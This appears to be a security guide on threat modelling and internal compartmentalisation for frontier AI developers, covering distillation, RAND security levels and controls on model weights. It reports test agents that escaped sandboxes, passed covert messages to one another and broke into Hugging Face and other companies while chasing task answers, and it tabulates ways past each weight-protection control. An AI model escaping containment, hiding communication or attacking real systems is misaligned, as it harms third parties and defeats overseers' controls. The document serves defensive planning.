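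Anthropic made a judgment of this kind about Claude Mythos, a class of models with advanced hacking abilities. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, more AI agents were working inside the company, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. The effort took priority over research where necessary, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Delaney and colleagues report that an early version of Mythos Preview had been available inside Anthropic since February 24, so the effort began at least five weeks after staff could use the model.

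States may have motives other than money. An intelligence agency may want a military advantage, knowledge of what a rival can do, or assurance that its country isn't falling behind, and it doesn't need a buyer for any of these. It already employs hackers, so attacking one more target costs it less than it would cost a crime group, and its staff have less reason to fear arrest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage campaign, linked by the company to Russia, whose operators stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days studying how it worked. The motive was probably military.

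Some consequences of an attack, such as diplomatic retaliation or the loss of a zero-day saved for another use, matter more to a state than to a criminal, but outsiders can't put a dollar figure on them. The calculation is useful for assessing criminals and corporate spies. For states, the team should judge ability and intent directly, and it should treat a strategically important model as a target even if the theft would cost more than it earned.

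### How AI makes attacks cheaper and faster

AI also lowers the attacker's costs. If it cuts the cost of the $20 million attack to $5 million and the chance of success stays at 10 percent, an attacker trying to steal the $100 million model goes from losing $10 million on average to gaining $5 million. Anthropic's September report describes the same change in real attacks. AI reduces the skill and labor each campaign requires but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so attackers can profit from targets that were previously not worth attacking.

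The report covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases show how much a few people could do with AI agents.

| Attackers | Scale | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Many companies, plus about 200 customers of one software provider | Went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
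| One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 targets | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in about four days | Tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed |
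| Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 targets | Had AI agents rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them |

The attack on 30 AI companies matters most to a frontier developer. The attacker had previously stolen from hotel-booking and financial technology companies, then switched to AI companies and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a model that Anthropic had not released. Every attempt failed, and the stated goal was access to the model, not its weights. Still, the attack is direct evidence that a criminal with no known state backing considers an unreleased model worth pursuing. The attacker also stole other companies' AI access keys and used them to continue the attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and the activity appeared under their names.

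These cases are limited as evidence because Anthropic chose the most notable ones, can see only the attackers who used Claude, and can't observe how the same people would have done without AI. But none of the intrusions used Anthropic's strongest models, so attackers with better tools could probably do more. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, and no operation depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The cases are strong evidence that one person can now attack dozens of organizations at once, but weaker evidence that the same person could get through the defenses around a frontier model.

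Anthropic goes further and writes that the main difference between criminal groups and states is "no longer sophistication but intent". That is too strong for a company protecting weights, because a state can place an employee inside the company, tamper with hardware on its way to a data center or use its legal powers, and a language model gives a lone hacker none of these abilities. But RAND defines its attacker classes partly by headcount and budget, and one person with $10,000 can now do work that once took a team. It would be reasonable to keep the classes but raise the ratings of attackers with smaller budgets on routes where AI does most of the labor, such as searching for outdated software. The ratings for bribery and break-ins need less change.

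An attacker's speed also affects the ratings. If an intruder can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, a defense that depends on someone reading the logs the next morning deserves little credit.

### AI agents that broke into real companies

An AI agent with access to internal systems can cause harm whether or not a person directs it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems.

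OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, inside closed environments meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in a service these environments shared. They used the service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. No person had told them to do this. An unreleased research model did most of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

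Hugging Face noticed the breach first and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected it to the breach the next day.

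OpenAI had earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not grasp the significance. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed. A letter to OpenAI from US congressman Greg Casar says the company's systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 as well as July 5. The threat model seems to have been part of the problem, because people who expected a software fault or an outside intruder had little reason to suspect that agents cooperating across separate tests had caused an outage.

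OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. It was initially able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed. The models did not have to break out of their test environment, because Irregular, an outside company that built the tests, had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no connection. Meta disclosed an incident of its own on August 5. The Next Web reports that all three developers used Irregular, which attributed the Meta and Anthropic incidents to a faulty configuration.

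Anthropic had to revise its first account of its incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behavior, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its targets might be real, it still attacked. In a simulated repeat of one situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

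A strong drive to finish its task is therefore enough of a motive for an agent in a threat model, especially if the task is impossible. The agent doesn't need to want to escape or harm anyone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in its test, and 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. A team can predict this kind of trouble by looking for tasks with no legitimate solution.

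The rating should also be specific to the setting in which a model runs. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software. Developers remove such safeguards during testing to measure a model's full ability, so the riskiest setting may be one that customers never see.

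The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argues in *AISN #78* that strong containment will take years to build while models improve much faster, so escapes will continue unless companies deliberately slow development. OpenAI's incident supports this argument better than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that the company had tested. Anthropic's models went through an open connection that a routine check before the test could have found. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will make some such mistakes, and each one can do more harm as models become more capable.

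OpenAI isolated its test environments, limited internet access, quarantined the research model's weights, and began to require monitoring of models' reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules. Testers must now confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and they must tell the model which systems it may touch. Anthropic now lists three kinds of threat: theft of weights and other secrets, its own models breaking out of its systems, and attackers using its models or other models against it.

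The threat model should list what each agent could reach if it ignored its instructions, including systems that belong to other companies. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and complained in September that the company had not answered. A company may have good reasons not to publish the answer, but its security team needs to know it.

### Copying a model through its answers

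Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers without taking the original model's weights. The original model's written reasoning is especially valuable because the new model can learn from it how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a form of theft when someone covertly distills another company's model against that company's terms.

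Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI developers, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report, Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to a larger group. The two reports cover different periods, so the daily averages here are more comparable than the totals.

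| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

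Better detection may account for part of the increase. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime, without giving volumes.

In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The September 8 warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and dates the activity to at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. An NSA statement reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* adds that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks.

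The number of exchanges is good evidence of large-scale copying. It does not show how much of a rival model's ability came from the copying, so the claim about a "core" strategy needs other support. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies also face lawsuits over the material they trained on. The lawsuits affect whether the complaint is fair, but a security team has to deal with the threat either way.

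Distillation needs its own row in the threat model because controls on the weights do not prevent it. The attacker poses as one customer or thousands, and the defenses are identity checks, detection of unusual traffic and limits on how much of its reasoning a model reveals. The rating for distillation depends on who can use the model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. When a model is available only inside the company, outsiders who want its abilities have to steal the weights or gain access some other way, which makes theft relatively more attractive.

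The threat model also needs rows for older models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, found that the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their protections weaker. Anthropic's research also found that a distilled model can help its user acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, so independent confirmation would help. If the finding is right, blocking questions on dangerous topics is not enough to stop those abilities from spreading.

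### Events that force a revision

A threat model goes out of date whenever the AI model, the attackers or the company changes. The team should decide in advance which events will trigger a review.

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Staff are about to get a much more capable model | What it is worth to a thief, what its agents could reach, and every exclusion |
| Tests suggest that a model is close to a capability threshold | Which attackers the defenses have to stop |
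| AI agents receive new permissions, or the company runs many more of them | What an agent could reach and who would notice |
| A model that is good at hacking becomes free to download | The ratings for attackers with little money or skill |
| A rival releases a comparable model | The value of a stolen copy, which may have fallen |
| A supplier gets a model with reduced safeguards | The supplier's systems, to the same standard as the company's own |
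| Another developer reports an incident | Whether the same thing has already happened unnoticed |
| Staff find activity that nobody can explain | Whether one of the document's assumptions is already false |

Regular reviews are also necessary because slow changes may not set off any of these triggers. According to Delaney and colleagues, laws in California and New York require frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The researchers recommend a new report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Quarterly reviews alone would be too slow. OpenAI's agents left their first message on May 12 and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, so all of this could have happened between two reviews.

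Reports from other developers can be more useful than a company's own alarms. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when its own earliest incident was about six months old. Each event on the list also needs a named person who can reopen the threat model and stop the affected work until someone has checked it. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in May, but that information did not reach the people who decided in July to restart the tests.

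## Dividing information and systems inside the company

A threat model shows which people and machines an attacker could use to reach each asset. If every researcher can read every document and log in to every cluster, an attacker could use nearly any person or machine in the company. Segmentation reduces the number by dividing information, people and systems so that access to one part does not give access to the rest.

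Information segmentation limits what each person knows, through project compartments, lists of who may enter them, and rules for documents and conversations. System segmentation limits what each account or machine can reach, through separate environments, separate credentials and a few controlled connections between them. A company needs both. If a researcher has no part in a project but her account can open its files, an attacker who takes over the account can read them. Locking the files also protects very little if the project's staff discuss it over lunch with colleagues outside it.

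### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

A company can keep its model weights on a few servers, but the methods for building and running its models exist in code, design notes, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Most of the staff who use these methods work on ordinary laptops. The July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers three kinds of algorithmic insight: ways to train a model, ways to improve it after training, and ways to run it faster or better.

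The most valuable ideas can take very little information to convey. Stealing weights means moving terabytes of data, but a thief could learn the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, from an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so it isn't enough for a company to protect only a few obviously valuable secrets.

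A thief can run stolen weights at once, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to make much use of a stolen training method. The thief can, however, use that method for every later model too. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained a year's worth of ideas could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

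Some ideas lose their value within weeks because a rival finds them independently or works them out from the finished product. Others stay valuable for years, so they justify more protection.

The July report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's 2024 study of weights.

| Category | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for ideas (2026) | New for ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 3 | |
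| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoned training data that makes a model reveal secrets |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Surveillance from outside or inside the building |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
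| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Former employees; drawing secrets out in conversation |

Only six vectors are new, so part of the change comes from regrouping. Still, 25 of the 44 vectors for stealing ideas fall under human intelligence, physical access or access to data and networks, compared with 15 of the 38 for weights. The specialists RAND consulted were most concerned about human intelligence. They also thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

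These are the judgments of 20 specialists, not measurements of how often each attack succeeds, so they are weak evidence for ranking one attack vector above another. They are still good evidence that a company should look beyond its network.

### Building a compartment

The same steps work for an idea, a set of files or a computing cluster. Suppose a company has a training recipe (a combination of techniques and settings) that lets it train models with much less computing power than its rivals need.

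1. The security team classifies the recipe by the damage that disclosure would do, using labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted". It lists every form the recipe takes, because the code, the design notes and the slides for executives could each give it away.
2. The team draws a boundary around the people and systems that need the recipe. It might separate training methods from methods for running models cheaply, or current products from future research. Ideas that would work in any rival's model deserve tighter boundaries.
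3. The company appoints an owner, who decides who may enter the compartment and what may leave it. The owner keeps a list of named people, and the login system enforces that list.
4. The owner grants access for a stated task and a limited time. Administrators can reach the most, so their extra rights should expire automatically and leave a record of what they did.
5. The owner regularly compares the list with the access that accounts really have, and removes anyone who has changed jobs or left. Companies can easily neglect this step, because few people complain about having too much access.

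Staff then need rules for everyday work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels, and at the third they call for each compartment to have its own confidentiality agreement and a codeword that gives no hint of its contents. They also call for watermarked documents and clear desks. The rules also have to cover whiteboards and conversations, which login systems can't protect.

People outside the compartment often need some of the information inside it. The owner can give them a summary that answers their question without revealing the method. For example, a team choosing training data may need to know which kinds of data work best with the recipe, but not how the recipe works. Writing and approving the summary takes time, and the person asking may not know enough to ask the right question.

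### Separating the systems

An AI developer can divide its computers into at least three environments, one for research experiments, one for large training runs, and one for serving finished models to customers. Each has its own accounts and keys, so a password stolen from a researcher's laptop does not give access to the servers that run models for customers.

Work still has to move between the separated systems. Code enters the training environment through a channel where someone reviews it, and finished weights leave through a transfer system that requires a second person's approval. The company blocks all other traffic between systems unless it has a reason to allow it. Firewalls at the edge of the company's network are not enough, because an intruder who has taken over one laptop will try to reach other internal systems.

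The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, gives a baseline. It recommends boundaries between network zones and extra checks, such as physical security keys, for entry to the most sensitive ones. Systems should never grant access based on the network alone, but should also check the user and the device. The group advises against credentials that never expire and recommends dividing duties so that no single person or team can make a change that affects the whole system.

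Shared services are a common weak point. Two environments may have separate accounts and networks but use the same login system, backup server or source of software packages. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet in 2026 through a shared service of this kind. A company should therefore treat every shared service as a crossing between environments, even if nobody meant it to be one.

Internal AI tools can also leak information between compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might explain the secret recipe to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly concerned about this. The assistant should search only the files that its user may open. That doesn't help if the company has trained the assistant on secret documents, because the model may repeat what it learned to anyone.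 The July report therefore allows models trained on sensitive ideas to be used only inside the same security boundary as those ideas.

### What compartments do in a company of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, including research managers and system administrators, and each has an independent 0.2 percent chance per year of being compromised by an attacker through a bribe, a stolen password or a careless conversation. The chance that a secret known to *n* people leaks in a given year is then 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

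| Arrangement for one secret recipe | People who could expose it | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 1,000 | 86% |
| A compartment of 50 researchers, 10 managers and 15 administrators | 75 | 14% |
| Full details only for 12 researchers, 3 managers and 5 administrators | 20 | 4% |
| The 75-person compartment, with a coding assistant that reveals its code to all staff | 1,000 | 86% |

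The compartment cuts the number of dangerous compromises by more than 90 percent, and one badly configured tool cancels the whole gain.

Compartments do much less to prevent leaks altogether. If each of the 1,000 people still knows some secret, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one of them remains 86 percent, though the attacker learns less from each success. Administrators who can open every compartment are an exception. With 15 of them, the attacker has about a 3 percent chance per year of getting everything, so reducing their access may help more than dividing researchers into smaller groups.

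A real attacker also chooses targets. If a foreign intelligence service knows which 75 people work on the recipe, it can concentrate on them, which raises each person's risk. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the membership lists secret too.

Dividing information into compartments slows research. If each researcher loses two weeks a year waiting for approvals and repeating work that another team has already done, a company with 1,000 researchers loses about 4 percent of its research time, or the work of 40 people. The company might accept this to protect a method that would save a rival a year, but not one that will be public in two months. Duplicated work is especially hard to notice because the two teams may never find out about each other.

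### What each of RAND's five levels adds

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the corresponding level for weights. A company may still choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas.

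The researchers illustrate the levels with a fictional data specialist, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on the mix of training data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

| Level | Main additions | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring for intruders; internal test models kept off the public internet | She opens the recipe herself, as any employee could |
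| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information; access by role; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists; divided networks; monitoring of transfers; no personal devices | A member of the other compartment writes a summary, and the first transfer between the two sets off an alert |
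| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; tracking of copied files; isolated networks; limits on travel and remote work | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a unique marker |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers; government-style vetting; no remote work | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an administrative office handles the request and a physical device carries the answer |

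At ISL1, one stolen password can expose every team's work. At ISL2, an attacker with Dr. Chen's password gets only her own team's material and the summary. From ISL4, full control of her team's servers doesn't help the attacker read the other team's files, which have different keys. At ISL5, the attacker needs a separate physical or human operation for each compartment, so the effort of stealing everything rises with the number of compartments. The example shows what the designers expect from each level and does not test whether the measures work.

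ISL2 is probably the best value, because most of its measures cost little and it requires changing habits more than buying equipment. ISL3 is the first level meant to stop an employee who wants to steal, and the first to slow work noticeably. ISL4 and ISL5 would change daily life for staff, who would have to report personal relationships that could expose them to pressure, submit publications for review and be screened when they leave secure areas. At ISL5, some might have to live on site.

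The specialists mostly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, they agreed that strong security would be expensive and might be necessary, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense. People from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals, while people from the intelligence community mostly considered both essential for defending against states. The two groups may disagree because they have seen different attacks.

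A company can't wait until it is sure it needs the upper levels, because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years. It also can't take back an idea that spread through the whole company before the compartment existed.

### OpenAI's tents

The best-known example of an AI company dividing information internally is OpenAI's "information tenting", which the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could work only on projects they were cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, says the policy covers sensitive algorithms and new products.

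OpenAI also divided its systems, keeping internal ones offline unless someone approved an internet connection. McKay adds in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that OpenAI kept proprietary technology on isolated computers, controlled office access with fingerprint scanners and limited discussion of projects in shared spaces.

All of these accounts repeat the same newspaper report, so they count as one source. That report relies on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI's own framework from April 2025 lists strict limits on access, which fits the report but does not confirm the details. OpenAI probably had tents of some kind, but it is much less certain how many it had, who could enter them and whether they have changed since.

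The reported measures span two RAND levels. Project clearances and rules about conversation resemble ISL3, while fingerprint checks and isolated networks are among the ISL4 measures for the most sensitive areas. Using a few ISL4 measures is not enough to provide ISL4 protection.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which tents don't prevent because the copying happens through the public product. Tents do protect unreleased methods from spies and careless employees, which was a sensible aim even if distillation was the immediate complaint.

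A tent also protects some ideas only until release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an example of a concept that outsiders can easily notice and copy. OpenAI could keep the general idea secret only until customers saw o1, its first reasoning model. After that, it could hide only the details of how it had trained the model.

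### Safety staff and whistleblowers

Compartments can hide dangers from the people whose job is to find them. A safety researcher judging a new model may need to know what behavior its training rewarded, what data it used and what went wrong. If the only source is a summary by the team that built the model, that team controls the evidence about its own work. The team may leave out signs of a problem it hasn't recognized.

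The company can instead let a few safety reviewers read everything. In the hypothetical company, adding five readers would raise the yearly chance that the secret known to 75 people gets out from about 13.9 to 14.8 percent. Because the five can open every compartment, there is also about a 1 percent chance that an attacker compromises one of them and learns everything. That risk seems reasonable in exchange for an independent check, provided the reviewers have well-protected machines and don't report to the teams they review.

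Security staff also need to see activity across the company. OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face breach. The public accounts don't attribute this to the tents, but strict compartments make such failures more likely because each group sees only one odd event and can't connect it to the others. A company should let reports of suspicious activity pass between compartments even when research details can't.

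Anthropic, which recommends internal compartments for the whole industry, partly addresses the problem of secrecy by promising to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. All staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Employees who have read the full report can object if the public version leaves out something important.

When a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must also examine the report. Together, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and they publish a judgment on whether the other redactions were reasonable. Outside review is a stronger check than internal sharing alone because employees depend on the company for their jobs and may own its shares.

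Under the assumptions for the invented company, a document with 200 readers has a 33 percent chance of exposure in a year. A report shared this widely can safely explain how dangerous a model is and why the company thinks its protections are adequate, but it shouldn't contain a training recipe or a list of unfixed security flaws. A safety reviewer who needs those details still has to enter the compartment. The 200 readers can therefore check the company's overall reasoning well, but they are less able to check the evidence behind it.

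Smaller compartments make whistleblowing harder. If only 20 people know a fact, a company can narrow down the author of an anonymous report that mentions it to those 20. Some ISL4 measures, such as uniquely marked copies, make this worse. The marks help a company trace a leak to a foreign spy, but they would also identify an employee who gave a document to a regulator. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from ISL2 onward, and a company adding the ISL4 measures would have to make sure they don't undermine it.

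Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and choose who receives the report. The choices include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

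These promises make it easier to criticize the company, but they don't permit employees to publish confidential information. An employee whose evidence is all inside a compartment may be free to warn of a danger but unable to prove it. A named person outside the compartment who is cleared to examine such evidence would let the employee show the proof without breaking the rules.

### The restricted cryptographic findings

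In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately with unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

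Anthropic does publish such work when the risk is lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The unpublished findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so a reasonable classification rule would treat them differently even though the research is similar.

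People well beyond the two research teams already knew the secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their progress with the government since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the government asked the companies to pause it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

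Others learned at least part of the secret. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something". Each briefing may help defenders prepare, but it also spreads the information to people and systems that the owner doesn't control. The access list for a finding like this has to include government agencies and other companies, and the owner has to decide how much each needs to know.

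The companies were better at keeping the method secret than at hiding that it existed. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. A foreign intelligence service can use such hints to work out which company to target and what to look for. Rivals can also use them to avoid wasting effort, since a problem is much more attractive to work on when it is known to have a solution. Rules for a compartment therefore need to cover its existence as well as its contents.

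Partial secrecy also alarmed the public. The companies and the government have not named the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how people, lacking this information, speculated that widely used encryption was already broken and that banks were days or weeks from danger. The joint statement came only after a week of such rumors. Agreeing on a public explanation before the first hint became public might have prevented some of them.

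The case for restricting access to the attack method is still strong, because defenders can act without knowing how the attack works. The government and the companies told everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms built on mathematics that the findings don't affect. Publishing the attack method would have helped attackers immediately, while most organizations need months or years to replace their encryption. But without the details, a bank can't judge which of its systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers can't check whether the companies have understood the weakness correctly.

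The model that helped produce the written findings might be able to produce them again, so restricting access to the documents is also not enough. An employee outside the compartment or a thief with a copy of the weights could ask the model the right questions. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to keep both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and were tightening security around their most capable models. The compartment for a dangerous discovery should therefore include the model, its records of the work and anyone who can use it without those safeguards.

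Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others may find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. If the details stay secret until then, the secrecy will have protected those systems while they were vulnerable. Many other organizations will take longer, and the companies have given no date for publishing them.

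## Controlling access to the weights and limiting what can leave

Nobody can memorize a trillion weights the way they could memorize an idea, so a thief has to copy a very large file from a machine that holds it. A developer can control which machines hold the file, who can open it and how fast data can leave.

Anthropic has described its controls in two documents. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers what the company added when it first applied its ASL-3 standard, and the *Risk Report* (February 2026) has an appendix on the security of the weights. Like the ASL-3 standard, these controls do not cover targeted attacks by states or theft by employees with access to the weights.

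### Anthropic's ten controls

In 2025 Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls, and the February appendix lists ten notable ones. The table's last column gives a way to bypass each control, inferred from how the control works.

| Control | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Copying terabytes out quickly | A slow copy, or a disk that someone carries out |
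| Multi-party authorization | Opening the weights with one stolen account | Two people working together |
| Approved software only on staff devices | Running malware, however it arrives | Flaws in approved programs |
| Hardware security keys | Stealing a login through a fake web page | An intruder who already controls the device |
| Device authorization | Logging in from a personal or stolen computer | A compromised company laptop |
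| Cloud storage restrictions | Saving weights outside the company's own storage | Sending them out by another route |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Using a stolen login for long | Anything the thief can do within the hour |
| Network segmentation | Moving from a less sensitive system to the weights | Services that both systems share |
| Central monitoring | Acting without anyone noticing | Activity that looks normal or leaves no record |
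| Network source rules | Using stolen credentials from the thief's own machines | Using them from inside an approved network |

Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It attached caveats to six of them, but redacted the caveats and did not identify the six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the company the controls cover. Anthropic had also acknowledged gaps in 2025, when its planned next steps included reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

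The August report again excluded states that use new chains of zero-days, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that ASL-3 is too weak for an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The objection is reasonable because a thief could not get the same abilities by downloading a public model.

### Fewer copies, each one encrypted

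Training produces many copies of a model. The training software regularly saves the weights as checkpoints so that a machine failure does not destroy weeks of work, and a checkpoint from late in training is almost as valuable as the finished model. Researchers make more copies for experiments. The developer should delete the checkpoints it no longer needs, keep the rest in a few central stores and record where every copy is. It should also record every way to access each copy, because RAND counts weaker alternative logins as a separate attack route.

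According to ASIS, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights of unreleased models. They must also take measures to stop anyone copying those weights to devices the company doesn't manage. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

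A register works only if staff follow it, so a company also needs rules that its systems enforce. Anthropic, for example, restricts its cloud storage so that weights cannot be written to any location outside the company's perimeter.

The developer encrypts each stored copy of the weights and keeps the decryption keys in a separate system, so someone who steals a disk can't read the weights on it. Encrypting the weights as they move between data centers also protects them from someone who taps the cable. But neither kind of encryption stops a thief who can get the key. With ordinary encryption, a machine also has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so an intruder with full control of that machine can read them from its memory.

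### Using a model without reading its file

Most staff who work with a model never need its weight file. They can use a hardened interface, a program that accepts only a few types of request and has no command that returns the weights. A researcher can test the model by sending prompts and receiving answers, or fine-tune it by submitting training examples and settings. The system stores the fine-tuned version in the same protected place as the original.

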